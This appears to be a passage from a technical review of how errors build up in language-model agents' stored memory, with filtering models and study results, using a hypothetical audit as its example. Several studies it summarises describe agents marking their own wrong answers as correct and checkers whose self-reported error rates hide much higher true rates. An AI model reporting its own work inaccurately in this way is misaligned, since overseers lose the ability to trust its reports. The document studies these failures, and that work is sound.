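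The Critic's earlier review could catch the invented login by opening the cited search and finding no such event. This check doesn't depend on whether the story is coherent, because the Critic compares the finding with the source record.

Filtering for coherence reduces the share of false findings only if false findings fit the story less often than true ones do. Suppose 10% of findings are false. If 20% of the false findings and 95% of the true ones fit, keeping only those that fit cuts the false share to 2.3%. Random slips, such as a wrong date, might follow this pattern. But a language model tends to produce text that suits its context, so its false findings may fit more often than true ones. If 98% of the false findings and 90% of the true ones fit, the false share rises to 10.8%.

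Liu and Zhao tested something close to this with 70 sets of examples. Their false entries linked plausible facts by a relationship that the conversation had never established. Models accepted 65% to 88% of these entries when the facts were scattered through the conversation, but 0% to 10% when the researchers replaced the facts with irrelevant passages. The presence of the plausible facts made the false entries more convincing. The models judged single entries rather than whole timelines, so the percentages do not apply to Slack.

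One of the entries Liu and Zhao examined arose without tampering. In the conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. In the stored entry, she was building the academy with their support. Nothing in the conversation contradicted this version, and it was a neater story than the original.

The errors about Harrow Mills would also pass a coherence check. Falling revenue, a broken covenant and qualified accounts are all consistent with a company in trouble, so a bank letter confirming that the company had met its covenant would look like the mistake. Such a conflict is still useful if it prompts the software to recheck the evidence on both sides. Slack's list of gaps can include logical inconsistencies, so the Director can order that recheck as long as the Critic reports the conflict before dropping either finding.

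## How accurate a filter must be before it helps

Whether a filter helps depends largely on how quickly errors multiply and on what the filter deletes by mistake. It can therefore keep a memory usable even if it misses many errors, or do more harm than good even if it catches most of them.

### An illustrative model

Suppose a model works in rounds. Each round it adds *a* false entries to its stored memory, and each false entry already there leads to *s* more because the model rereads it. The filter then goes through the whole memory and removes a share *r* of the false entries. If E(t) is the number of false entries left after round t, then

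E(t+1) = (1 − r)[(1 + s)E(t) + a]

Each false entry in one round becomes (1 − r)(1 + s) false entries in the next. The total stays bounded only if this product is below 1, which means

r > s/(1 + s)

The values used here are invented. Let *a* be 1 and *s* be 0.1, so that every ten false entries lead to one more each round. The filter then has to remove just over 9% of the false entries per pass. That is a low bar, but clearing it narrowly still leaves a lot of errors:

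| Share removed per pass | False entries after 10 rounds | False entries in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.9 | no limit |
| 5% | 11.7 | no limit |
| 10% | 8.6 | 90 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The value of *s* matters a great deal and is hard to measure. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a similar effect in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. Their agent wrote database queries for 1,534 questions, marked its own answers as right or wrong, and consulted four similar past answers for each new question. It marked 76% of its wrong answers as right. The agent made errors on 32% of questions when none of the four past answers was a wrong answer marked right, and on 61% when all four were. From these figures, a model with feedback predicted that 45% of the answers marked right would be wrong. The prediction without feedback was 28%,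 and the actual share was 42%.

This is weaker evidence that errors multiplied than it appears, because the 28% assumes an error rate of 32%. The same agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. At that error rate, and with the same marking habits, about 43% of the answers marked right would be wrong even without any feedback. The agent may also have had a low error rate after good past answers partly because those questions were easier. However, Asadolahi and colleagues found the same pattern within each of three levels of difficulty, which is some evidence against this explanation.

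### Errors that every pass misses

In the illustrative model, the filter has a new chance to catch each error on every pass. If *r* is 0.5, an error has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten passes. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that each check multiplies the odds that an accepted item is correct by the acceptance rate for correct items divided by the rate for wrong ones. A filter that accepts 97% of correct entries and 50% of wrong ones would multiply the odds by 1.94 on each pass. A filter that accepts both at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged, however many times it runs.

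This multiplication requires the checks to make independent mistakes, which is unlikely when the same model rereads the same note. At the opposite extreme, the filter catches a share *r* of new errors on their first pass and never catches the rest:

E(t+1) = E(t) + (1 − r)(a + sE(t))

When *r* is 0.5, ten rounds now leave about 6.3 false entries instead of 1.1, and twenty rounds leave 16.5. No value of *r* below 1 stops the growth, but a high value slows it a lot. At 0.9, it takes fifty rounds to reach 6.4 false entries. A real filter probably falls between the two extremes.

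In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how many errors a checker misses. They had GPT-4o-mini check school maths answers from Qwen models of different sizes, without access to the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters, whose mistakes were more convincing. If a memory filter permanently missed errors at those rates, the second formula would give 1.3 and 7.1 false entries after ten rounds. Maths answers differ from audit notes, so these numbers only suggest a range.

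Stronger checkers missed 5% to 9% of the errors on harder problems. But one of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct answers. A memory filter this strict would discard many true entries.

A filter's own statistics would not include the errors it misses. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections to answers that a checker had rejected. The checker's estimate of the final error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

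### The cost of deleting true entries

If each pass also deletes 3% of the true entries, about 74% of the original ones remain after ten passes (0.97^10). Entries added later go through fewer passes, so if the same number arrive each round, about 85% of all true entries remain.

How many true entries are lost also depends on whether the filter repeats its mistakes. If it rejects the same 3% of true entries every time, it loses them only once. If it judges every entry afresh each round, it removes more errors but may also reject true entries it kept before. This is a reason to recheck an entry when new evidence arrives instead of every round.

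Whether a deletion is worthwhile depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let g be the benefit of removing a wrong entry and h the harm of removing a correct one. If ρ is the filter's precision, the share of flagged entries that are wrong, the average effect of acting on a flag is ρg − (1 − ρ)h. This is positive only if

ρ > h/(g + h)

Suppose that losing the warning about Harrow Mills's covenant would do three times as much harm as keeping a false entry. The filter would then need a precision above 75% to help. If the two errors did equal harm, it would still need a precision above 50%. The claim-checker in the earlier example had a precision of only 40%, so deleting everything it flagged would make the memory worse.

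Asadolahi and colleagues, who derive this condition, built a detector that looked for signs such as failed queries and empty results, and it had a precision of 90%. But high precision is easy to achieve when most entries are wrong. In another of their tests, only 15 of 144 trusted entries were correct. Lowering the scores of 123 entries at random affected about 13 of those 15. About nine in ten of the randomly chosen entries were wrong, yet the entries still trusted were no more reliable than before, and there were far fewer of them.

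Rewriting a doubtful entry keeps it in memory but can make a correct entry wrong. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that accuracy after many rounds of correction doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. If each round keeps a share k of correct entries correct and fixes a share c of wrong ones, accuracy approaches c/(1 − k + c). With k at 97% and c at 20%, a memory that starts 95% correct would fall toward 87%.

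Experiments have found the same problem. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models judged their own answers with 60% to 80% accuracy. When they corrected themselves using one such judgement per round, they introduced more wrong answers than they fixed.

Correction worked better when the right value came from a reference source. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes software that caught 82% of wrong molecular formulas and corrected 97% of those it caught, which cut the error rate from 22% to about 4%. For another chemical property, only 28% of the claims it flagged were wrong, so most of the corrections would have been applied to claims that were already right.

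### Deleting facts on the basis of faulty labels

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tests most directly how accurate a filter must be. It covers facts that were once true and have since changed. For example, if an auditor confirmed Harrow Mills's 2025 revenue as £39.6m, the unaudited figure of £38.6m would be out of date.

Vinayaka wrote 530 questions about invented people and their changing circumstances, such as someone who worked remotely and then moved to an office. Each question came with 9 to 11 stored statements, many of them irrelevant. The experiment separated the labelling of statements from what happened to them afterwards. Given the same labels, the software could do one of three things:

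- **Keep everything without labels.** The answering model received all the statements and had to work out which were current.
- **Keep everything with labels.** The model received all the statements, sorted and marked as current or not.
- **Delete.** The software removed statements labelled as replaced or expired, and kept historical ones only for questions about the past.

With perfect labels, deletion gave all three models tested a higher share of correct answers than keeping everything unlabelled. The share rose from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 58.3% to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet. Adding the same headings and bullet points without deleting anything made no clear difference in the two models Vinayaka tested this way.

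Vinayaka then replaced up to half the labels at random, using a fixed set of 204 questions. Deletion gained 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points with perfect labels and lost about 18 points in every model with the least accurate labels. It stopped helping when label accuracy fell to about 76% for GPT-4o-mini, 69% for Sonnet and 67% for Haiku.

A rerun with GPT-4o-mini also tested keeping everything, with labels. Gains and losses are in percentage points, relative to 62.3% correct when the model received everything unlabelled.

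| Labels correct | Needed current facts deleted | Effect of deleting | Effect of labelling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 89.4% | 5.4% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83.2% | 9.3% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 73.7% | 16.7% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61.2% | 25.5% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 54.7% | 27.9% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Labelling without deletion is still risky. It kept every needed fact available to the model, but wrong labels still led the model to the wrong fact. When the labels' accuracy is unknown, Vinayaka recommends keeping everything and leaving the labels off.

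### Why there is no single pass mark

In the rerun, deletion stopped helping GPT-4o-mini at about 72% label accuracy, compared with 76% in the first run. The model and questions were the same, but different labels were wrong. Overall label accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether deletion will help.

This is clearer with labels from an actual system. A simple rule that ordered statements by date labelled 81.2% of them correctly. At that accuracy, the table suggests that deletion should have raised GPT-4o-mini's score by about 6 or 7 points, but the score did not improve. The rule treated a repeated statement as a duplicate, so if someone moved from Boston to Austin and back to Boston, it ignored the return and labelled Boston as out of date. Deletion with perfect labels helped most in these cases, so mislabelling them did the most damage.

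The type of mistake a filter makes also matters. In a test with Haiku on 150 questions, Vinayaka introduced false drops and false keeps separately. At the lower error setting, deletion gained 18.0 points with false keeps but only 4.7 with false drops. When the error setting was doubled, deletion gained 10.7 points with false keeps and lost 3.3 with false drops, although that loss could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of mistake was clear at both settings.

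A false keep leaves the model with both the old fact and the new one, so it may still choose correctly, but a false drop removes the right answer from memory.

This reasoning may not hold for hallucinations. If the memory contains both revenue figures for Harrow Mills, the model can use the audited one. But if it contains the invented note "The auditor qualified the accounts", there may be no correct note about the auditor's opinion to compare it with. Keeping an invented fact could therefore do more harm than keeping an outdated one. Vinayaka's experiment tested only outdated facts, so it doesn't show which mistake does more harm when the errors are invented facts.

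The questions were also synthetic, built from templates. Vinayaka tried the method on an existing public test of edited facts, where some questions required the model to link several facts. Deletion at first lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on the multi-fact questions from 9% to 4%, because an earlier step had grouped unrelated facts together and the filter kept only the latest fact in each group. After Vinayaka changed that step to split each question into parts, deletion raised the score from 14% to 28%. But Vinayaka had adjusted the instructions using the same questions, and on 100 new questions the gain was 3 points, which could be chance.

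It is unclear how accurate the labels would be in everyday use. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models and memory systems on 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid. The best answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. This score measures answers, not labels, so it can't be compared directly with Vinayaka's crossing points, but it suggests that outdated entries are hard to spot. Vinayaka also ran the memory product Mem0 on 102 of the synthetic questions. It answered 48.0% correctly, compared with 57.8% for a model that received every statement unlabelled. Mem0 also has to search for its entries, so faulty deletion may not be the cause of its lower score.

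### Testing before deleting

An organisation can test the filter on its own work instead of guessing at a threshold. Vinayaka split the 204 questions in half. At each of the six levels of label accuracy, the software used the first half to compare deleting with keeping everything, then applied the better option to the second half.

This calibration gate chose deletion at the three highest levels of label accuracy and kept everything at the other three. Across all six levels, the share of questions answered correctly was 65.5% with the gate, 64.1% with always deleting, and 56.9% with always keeping everything unlabelled. A gate that always made the best choice would have reached 66.2%.

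The average may understate how useful the gate is. Always deleting did well overall because the labels were fairly good at half the levels. With the worst labels, always deleting led to correct answers on 46.1% of questions, compared with 56.9% for the gate. The gate also wrongly kept everything at one level where deletion would have gained about 4 points.

The method requires questions with known answers, drawn from the same kind of work. For an audit, someone could take a finished file, write questions whose answers depend on entries that changed, and compare the system's answers with and without deletion. The questions should cover facts that changed and later changed back, as well as rare facts that a report needs, because an average over easy questions could hide the errors that deletion causes in these cases.

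### Filters that ignore order

Guo and Guo (2026) prove in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* that filters that ignore the order of entries can't identify outdated ones, however well they judge each entry. Examples include keyword search and scoring each note's importance separately, when dates don't affect the score.

Their example is a log of permissions for computer services. Suppose it records that a service was granted access to a database, and that this access was then alternately withdrawn and reconfirmed, 32 times each. The last of these 65 events is a reconfirmation, so the service has access. If the last two events were swapped, the service would not have access.

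Now suppose the filter keeps two of the 65 lines. Because it ignores order, it is no more likely to keep the last withdrawal than any of the other 31, and the same is true of the reconfirmations. The chance that it keeps either of the last two events is therefore at most 2/32, or 1/16. Otherwise, the kept lines could have come from either version of the log, and even a perfect reader can only guess. The error rate is at least half of 15/16, or about 47%. In general, if the filter keeps *b* of *m* such events,

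error ≥ 1/2 − b/(m − 1)

In Guo and Guo's tests with these numbers, three filters of this kind had error rates of 48% to 50%. Putting dates on the kept lines doesn't solve the problem, because the filter has usually already discarded the lines that matter.

Few facts in an audit change 64 times, and the bound is much weaker for short histories. It falls to zero with five events and two kept lines. But the same three filters had error rates of 38% to 50% on histories that short, so the practical problem isn't limited to long histories.

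Keeping the most recent lines about the service's access removes the error in this example, but it fails when a recent entry has no authority. In a second set of logs, the security office made a decision, and a lower-ranking office then issued orders that could not override it. A filter that kept the latest two lines had an error rate of 50%. A filter that kept the last event that took effect made no errors in either set.

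### A model that keeps its own ledger

A model could in principle apply such rules itself while rewriting its notes. Guo and Guo tested this by having Qwen2.5-14B maintain a ledger of current permissions, which it rewrote after every 16 events, and then asking it whether a particular service had access. The model answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly after 32 events, but only 50% after 256 events, the same as guessing.

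The ledgers had space left, using an average of 171 of their 256 tokens, but only 8 of the 80 final ledgers mentioned the permission in question. The model had dropped entries it treated as inactive and never restored them. Losing about 13% of entries at each of 16 rewrites would leave the same proportion, compared with a 3% loss per rewrite in the illustration.

Given one line at a time, the model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 event lines correctly. After 256 events, it answered 80% of the questions correctly when ordinary software used those interpretations to update the list of permissions, but only 59% when the model used them to update the list itself. Letting the model overwrite entries but not delete them raised this to about 70%. The remaining loss came from mistakes in what the model wrote.

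This division of labour suits permissions because five explicit rules determine what replaces what, but such rules can settle only some of the conflicts in an audit file.

Stronger models may also be able to do without a ledger when the record is short. The much larger gpt-oss-120b answered 95% of the questions correctly using the full log of 256 events, compared with 99% using the ledger kept by software. With 1,024 events, its score fell to 87% with the full log but stayed at 99% with the ledger.

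## Experiments on screening what is stored

Vinayaka chose how accurate the labels would be. In practice, a filter is only as accurate as its judge, which can be a model or something with access to the right answer. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of judge in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*.

### Agents that copy their past work

The researchers tested three agents that store finished tasks and look up similar ones as examples:

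- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records, and uses four past examples each time.
- AgentDriver plans a short stretch of a car's path, and uses one.
- The CIC-IoT agent decides which type of attack a sample of network traffic contains, and uses three.

The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer tended to resemble the stored answer. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. It helps when the stored answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake, store the result and later copy that too.

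An agent could store nothing new and rely on a fixed set of examples, store every finished task, or store only the tasks that a judge approved. The "coarse" judge was a language model that was not given the correct answer, except for EHRAgent, where it was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The "strict" judge, which stood in for a human expert, was software that compared each answer with the correct one or, for driving, measured how far the planned path was from a reference path.

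To see whether mistakes spread, the researchers reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. At first, the agent did worse with its own paths than with the correct ones under every storage rule. The gap then widened when the agent stored everything or when a model chose what to store. With the strict judge, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own approved paths than with the correct ones.

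AgentDriver also worked well with a fixed set of correct examples and nothing new stored. But when the researchers added random errors to that set, performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. For EHRAgent, a memory capped at its original size of 100 records did better when the agent could replace weak records than when the set stayed fixed.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right with selective storage. The last three columns add rules for deleting records later.

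| Agent | Judge | No deletion | Delete rarely used records | Delete records that led to poor results | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Model | 31.4 | 30.3 | 32.0 | 29.5 |
| EHRAgent | Correct answers | 38.9 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| AgentDriver | Model | 37.0 | 36.4 | 34.0 | 35.6 |
| AgentDriver | Correct answers | 50.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| CIC-IoT | Model | 60.7 | 59.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
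| CIC-IoT | Correct answers | 63.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 63.5 |

When no records were deleted, agents scored higher with the strict judge than with the model as judge, by 7.5 points on health records, 13.9 on driving and 2.7 on network attacks. Memory size does not explain the driving result, because AgentDriver ended with nearly the same number of records under both judges (1,161 and 1,178).

The health-record agent was lenient when it judged its own answers. Under the strict judge, its memory grew from 100 records to 1,012, so 912 answers passed. If those were the 38.9% that counted as correct, the agent had worked through roughly 2,350 tasks. When it judged itself, it stored 1,781 new records, although only about 735 of its answers were right, so more than half of the new records must have been wrong.

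### Deleting records that led to poor results

The first deletion rule removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved. Under the strict judge, it cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy, so most of the original records were contributing little.

The second rule deletes a record after the agent has used it about five times, if those later tasks went badly on average. The rule raised accuracy by almost four points on health records and more than four on network attacks when the later tasks were scored against correct answers. When a model scored them instead, the rule lowered the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy by 7.6 points, because the model misjudged which tasks had gone badly and the rule then deleted useful examples.

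Some of the deleted records contained correct answers, but the tasks they described looked similar to new ones that needed a different solution. A filter that checks only whether a record is correct would have kept them.

Xiong and colleagues describe the results of later tasks as "free quality labels" for stored memory, but using them this way requires some means of knowing whether those tasks succeeded. In financial forecasting, market outcomes eventually show whether a forecast was right. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that the same stored experience made a forecasting model much more accurate when the system used such outcomes to curate its memory, and less accurate than it was with no memory when the system did not. An auditor drafting the Harrow Mills report gets no such signal, because writing the next paragraph would not reveal that the note about the covenant was wrong.

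### Reviewing a literature review as the model writes it

A literature review is closer to a professional report, since the writer has to find sources, take notes on them and cite them for each statement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation*, built a system called SGMC for this. GPT-4.1 plays all the roles in it:

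1. One agent searches for papers, and another builds an outline from their titles and abstracts. They repeat this for any section that is still too broad.
2. For each part of the outline, an agent extracts passages from the papers and another drafts the text. The first then rereads the papers with the draft in hand and looks for better evidence, for up to four rounds.
3. A managing agent reviews the output of every step and sends it back for revision, again up to four times. It works from a checklist based on past feedback that led to the fewest further corrections.

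The third part is the closest to a filter, although it revises weak material instead of rejecting it. In the paper's formula, the managing agent reads the output and the checklist but not the source papers. The agent that revises the material does have the source papers.

GPT-4o scored the reviews on 20 topics. Citation recall measures whether the cited passages fully support the statements, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Both are percentages here:

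| System | Recall, 8,000 tokens | Recall, 64,000 tokens | Precision, 8,000 tokens | Precision, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search and writing | 78.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 62.0 |
| AutoSurvey | 82.5 | 82.3 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| SurveyX | 85.7 | 85.1 | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| SGMC | 98.2 | 97.3 | 89.3 | 87.9 |

SGMC had the best scores at both lengths, so it made fewer errors throughout. But its scores fell by about a point as the reviews got longer, slightly more than the scores of AutoSurvey and SurveyX did. Only the comparison with simple search and writing suggests that SGMC slowed the accumulation of errors. Length is also a rough measure of accumulation here, because SGMC drafts each part from its own set of papers.

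When Zhang and colleagues removed the managing agent's review, precision fell from 89.3% to 80.8%, meaning that the share of citations that failed to support their statements rose from 10.7% to 19.2%. This effect is large, but removing the review also removed every revision that followed from it. Testing a version that revised its work without a review would show how much the extra attempts achieved by themselves. The researchers ran this comparison only on reviews of 8,000 tokens, where errors had the least time to build up.

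The system did less well on a harder set of 195 topics. At 64,000 tokens, its recall was 86.6% and its precision was 82.0%, compared with 93.1% and 87.8% for published reviews written by people. In a sample of 10,000 reviews from a public version of the service, recall ranged from 73.5% in education to 85.8% in computer science. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their search engine covers the social sciences poorly, which filtering the notes could not fix.

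### Separating entries by type

*MemGuard*, by Ha, Kim and colleagues, describes a system that sorts what it stores into lasting facts, single events and rules of behaviour, because entries on the same topic can carry different weight. For example, a memory might hold the fact that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms, a record that a friend took ibuprofen and felt better, and a rule to suggest common painkillers for headaches. A model that treats all three as the same kind of evidence may recommend ibuprofen to someone with asthma.

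The system splits a conversation into individual statements and assigns each a type. It then rereads the conversation for statements it missed and decides whether to add each statement, use it to update an older entry, or skip it. The researchers call this rereading self-verification, but it adds missing statements and does not remove false ones.

On HaluMem, the test of memory systems described earlier, 89.5% of the new system's stored entries were accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best of six others. However, the new system ran on GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the researchers copied the other scores from a study that used GPT-4o both to run the systems and to judge them. When they reran the new system with GPT-4o in both roles on a fifth of the data, its accuracy was 74.5%. This reduced its lead from about 28 points to 13, so the difference in models may account for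 much of the original lead.

Although the system stored better entries, it answered fewer of HaluMem's questions correctly than MemOS did, 59.5% compared with 67.2%. Their hallucination rates were similar, at 16.3% for the system and 15.2% for MemOS.

The researchers removed parts of the system on a different test, PerLTQA, which asks questions about people's lives:

| Version | Correct answers |
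|---|---|
| One shared store, with the second reading | 76.3% |
| Separate stores | 69.7% |
| Separate stores, searched by type | 74.2% |
| The same, with links between related entries (full system) | 79.4% |
| Full system without the second reading | 77.7% |

Separating the entries lowered accuracy until the system could also choose which stores to search and follow links between them. The second reading added 1.7 points. A-MEM, an existing memory system, scored 80.6% in the same setting, slightly more than the full system. These tests measured the finished memory and did not track its errors from round to round. The system also takes about 18 seconds to write ten entries, compared with 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

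### Checking each entry against the conversation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct filter in *Beyond Static Summarization*. In their system, ProMem, GPT-4o-mini drafts memory entries from a conversation, and Llama 3.1 8B separately extracts events and details. ProMem then adds any event that matches no entry in the draft.

ProMem then checks each entry for hallucinations. It pairs the entry with the most relevant turn of the conversation, and a small entailment model decides whether the turn supports the entry. If not, ProMem splits the entry into smaller facts and tests each one. A language model rewrites or discards any facts that fail, so an entry with one wrong detail can keep its correct ones.

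Yang and colleagues removed each check while leaving the rest of the system in place, and tested the results on HaluMem. GPT-4o graded the answers, with human review:

| Version | Needed facts stored | Accuracy of entries | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Answers with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% | 94.7% | 63.4% | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| No hallucination check | 80.8% | 93.4% | 60.4% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
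| No check for missing events | 69.5% | 94.5% | 58.5% | 18.0% | 23.6% |
| Single extraction, no checks | 54.0% | 92.6% | 50.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The hallucination check cut hallucinated answers by four points and raised correct ones by three. It also left slightly more answers incomplete, perhaps because it discarded some useful facts. Looking for missing events raised correct answers more, which is consistent with the earlier finding that memory systems lose most facts at extraction.

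Accuracy in this table barely changed, partly because it is a narrow measure. Memobase, for example, scores 92.2% on it but 32.3% on HaluMem's broader measure of whether stored entries are accurate. The four-point fall in hallucinated answers may be better evidence that the check removed something harmful.

The check flagged 8.4% of GPT-4o-mini's output and 15.8% of Llama's. In a test where Llama both wrote the memory and answered the questions, ProMem's entries were about as accurate as Mem0's (82.3% and 82.6%) but covered more facts. Llama answered 49% of the questions correctly with ProMem and 38% with Mem0. With this weaker model, ProMem's advantage seems to have come from storing more facts.

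ProMem would have trouble checking some audit notes because it compares each entry with only one turn. For example, the fall in Harrow Mills's revenue follows from two figures together, but not from either one alone. The language model would then have to decide whether to discard a correct calculation.

### Requiring two models to agree

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, studied agents that store advice for future tasks, whereas the systems described so far store what happened or what somebody wrote. Suppose an airline doesn't let customers pay for booking changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay with one, and the payment fails. The agent may conclude that it did the steps in the wrong order, and store the advice to reorder them and try again. Zhu and colleagues call this a *self-confirmation trap* because the agent turns its own mistake into a recommendation.

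The EDV framework uses three models: MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7. Two of them attempt each task twice. The third compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two then vote separately on each lesson, and EDV stores it only if both approve. The voters can read all four attempts, the rules and the responses from the software, but not the correct answer.

To test the vote by itself, people judged the lessons from customer-service tasks before any filtering, and found 80% correct. For every 125 lessons, the rules below would keep these numbers:

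| Rule | Correct lessons kept, of 100 | Wrong lessons kept, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 25 |
| First reviewer approves | 90 | 10 |
| Second reviewer approves | 88 | 8 |
| Both approve | 82 | 3 |
| Keep 85 at random | 68 | 17 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree raised the share of stored lessons that were correct from 80% to 96.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have approved about 3.2 of the 25 wrong lessons, close to the 3 they did approve. The different models therefore seem to have missed different errors, although the paper does not give the number of lessons used to calculate the percentages.

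The vote rejected 40 lessons, of which 22 were wrong and 18 were correct, a precision of 55%. That is just enough to help if discarding a correct lesson does as much harm as keeping a wrong one, but well short of the 75% needed in the earlier covenant example.

Screening improved the agent's work less than it improved its memory. MiniMax-M2.1 completed 88.6% of retail tasks with EDV's screened lessons, 87.1% when EDV stored every proposed lesson, and 82.2% with no memory, so most of the improvement came from having lessons at all. Adding a similar two-model vote to another system that learns from four attempts raised its score from 86.0% to 86.4%. In EDV, the vote added only about 6% to the tokens used to build the memory.

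The system had already drawn lessons from these tasks. On tasks it had not seen, covering airlines, retail and telecoms, EDV averaged 85.1%, compared with 81.1% for the other system and 76.4% for an agent without memory. This comparison did not test EDV without the vote, so the results reflect EDV as a whole.

A further experiment shows that a wrong lesson can cause errors. Zhu and colleagues picked retail tasks where the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be a trap, and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions. The agent repeated the mistake in 50% of runs with the lesson, 30% with the lesson removed, and 20% with it corrected. The agent still made the mistake fairly often without the lesson, which suggests that it would have written similar lessons again. Because the researchers chose only cases with a trap, the figures do not measure how much damage traps do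 overall.

The researchers also tested EDV's memory at four points as it grew, with GLM-4.7 doing the tasks. Performance with EDV rose from 88.6% to 90.9%. Performance with ReasoningBank, which learns from one attempt per task and has no vote, rose from 82.5% to 83.0%, then fell to 81.5%. Errors building up in ReasoningBank's memory could explain the decline, but four measurements without margins of error are weak evidence, and the test included no version of EDV without the vote to isolate the vote's effect.

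### How much of the gain came from self-filtering

The experiments differ in what they can attribute to the filter:

| System | What judged the entries | Test of the filter alone | What judged the outcome | Error followed over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, AgentDriver and CIC-IoT | A model, or correct answers | Yes, against storing everything | Correct answers | Yes |
| SGMC | The model that wrote them | No, review and revision removed together | GPT-4o | Only by length of review |
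| MemGuard | The model that wrote them | No, the check removed was for missing facts | GPT-4.1 | No |
| ProMem | An entailment model, then a language model | Yes | GPT-4o, with human review | No |
| EDV | Two models that had attempted the task | Yes | The benchmark's own test of success | At four points, but not for the vote alone |

ProMem and EDV provide the best evidence that a model-based filter can help, with isolated gains of three points and one and a half points, respectively. ProMem compares entries with the original conversation, while EDV gives its reviewers a record of four attempts and requires two different models to agree. Both filters therefore differ from a model that rereads its own notes and decides which ones look right, and some of the gain comes from the material they consult and, in EDV, from the second model's judgment.

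EHRAgent comes closest to filtering its own memory without help. It stored an answer whenever it considered the task finished, and its memory filled with wrong answers. The judges for the other two agents could see the task but had no correct answer to compare with, and for AgentDriver their screening did not stop errors from spreading. The large gains in those experiments came from outside labels that someone drafting an audit would not have.

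SGMC is the main exception, because the same model, GPT-4.1, wrote and reviewed the text and the improvement was large. The result is harder to trust, though, because the grader, GPT-4o, also comes from OpenAI. If both models tend to accept the same weak citations, the review would leave those citations in place and the grader would count them as sound. Having people check a sample of the citations, with and without the review, would show how often that happens.

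## Experiments on models that prune and rewrite their own memory

Many memory systems let a model delete, merge and reword entries long after they passed a filter. *Consolidation* means rewriting several stored entries into fewer or more general ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of its effects.

### Lessons from correct solutions

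Their main experiments used puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. Each puzzle gives ten pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the program might have to keep the largest object and erase the others.

GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers gave it correct solutions to the same 19 and had it write general lessons from them, so any bad lessons could not be due to errors in the solutions. In one version, the model used all the solutions together at each update of its lessons. In the other, it updated them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 18 of the 19 with the lessons from the first version but only 10 (52.6%) with those from the second.

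The paper's abstract gives 54% as the model's failure rate, but in the results 54% is its success rate. Zhang repeats the abstract's version in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web article about the study.

Some of the fall from 100% was probably chance, because the model had happened to solve these 19 puzzles once and might have failed some of them on a second attempt even without lessons. Over ten repeats, it averaged 70.0% with lessons from all the solutions together and 55.8% with lessons updated after every puzzle, a much smaller gap than 18 against 10.

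A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a better baseline. GPT-5.4 scored 58.5% on these without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. Each score is an average over ten runs, so the 20-point drop is the most reliable estimate of the damage from repeated consolidation.

### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues found three mechanisms. In the first, the model grouped examples that did not belong together. One kind of puzzle required keeping only the objects inside a frame, but GPT-5.4's lesson for it added a step that compared the shapes inside and outside the frame and recoloured the centre of any match. That step mixed in parts of two other kinds of puzzle, and no puzzle in the set required the combination. When the model could choose what to keep, it stored examples of all six kinds only after seeing 568 examples.

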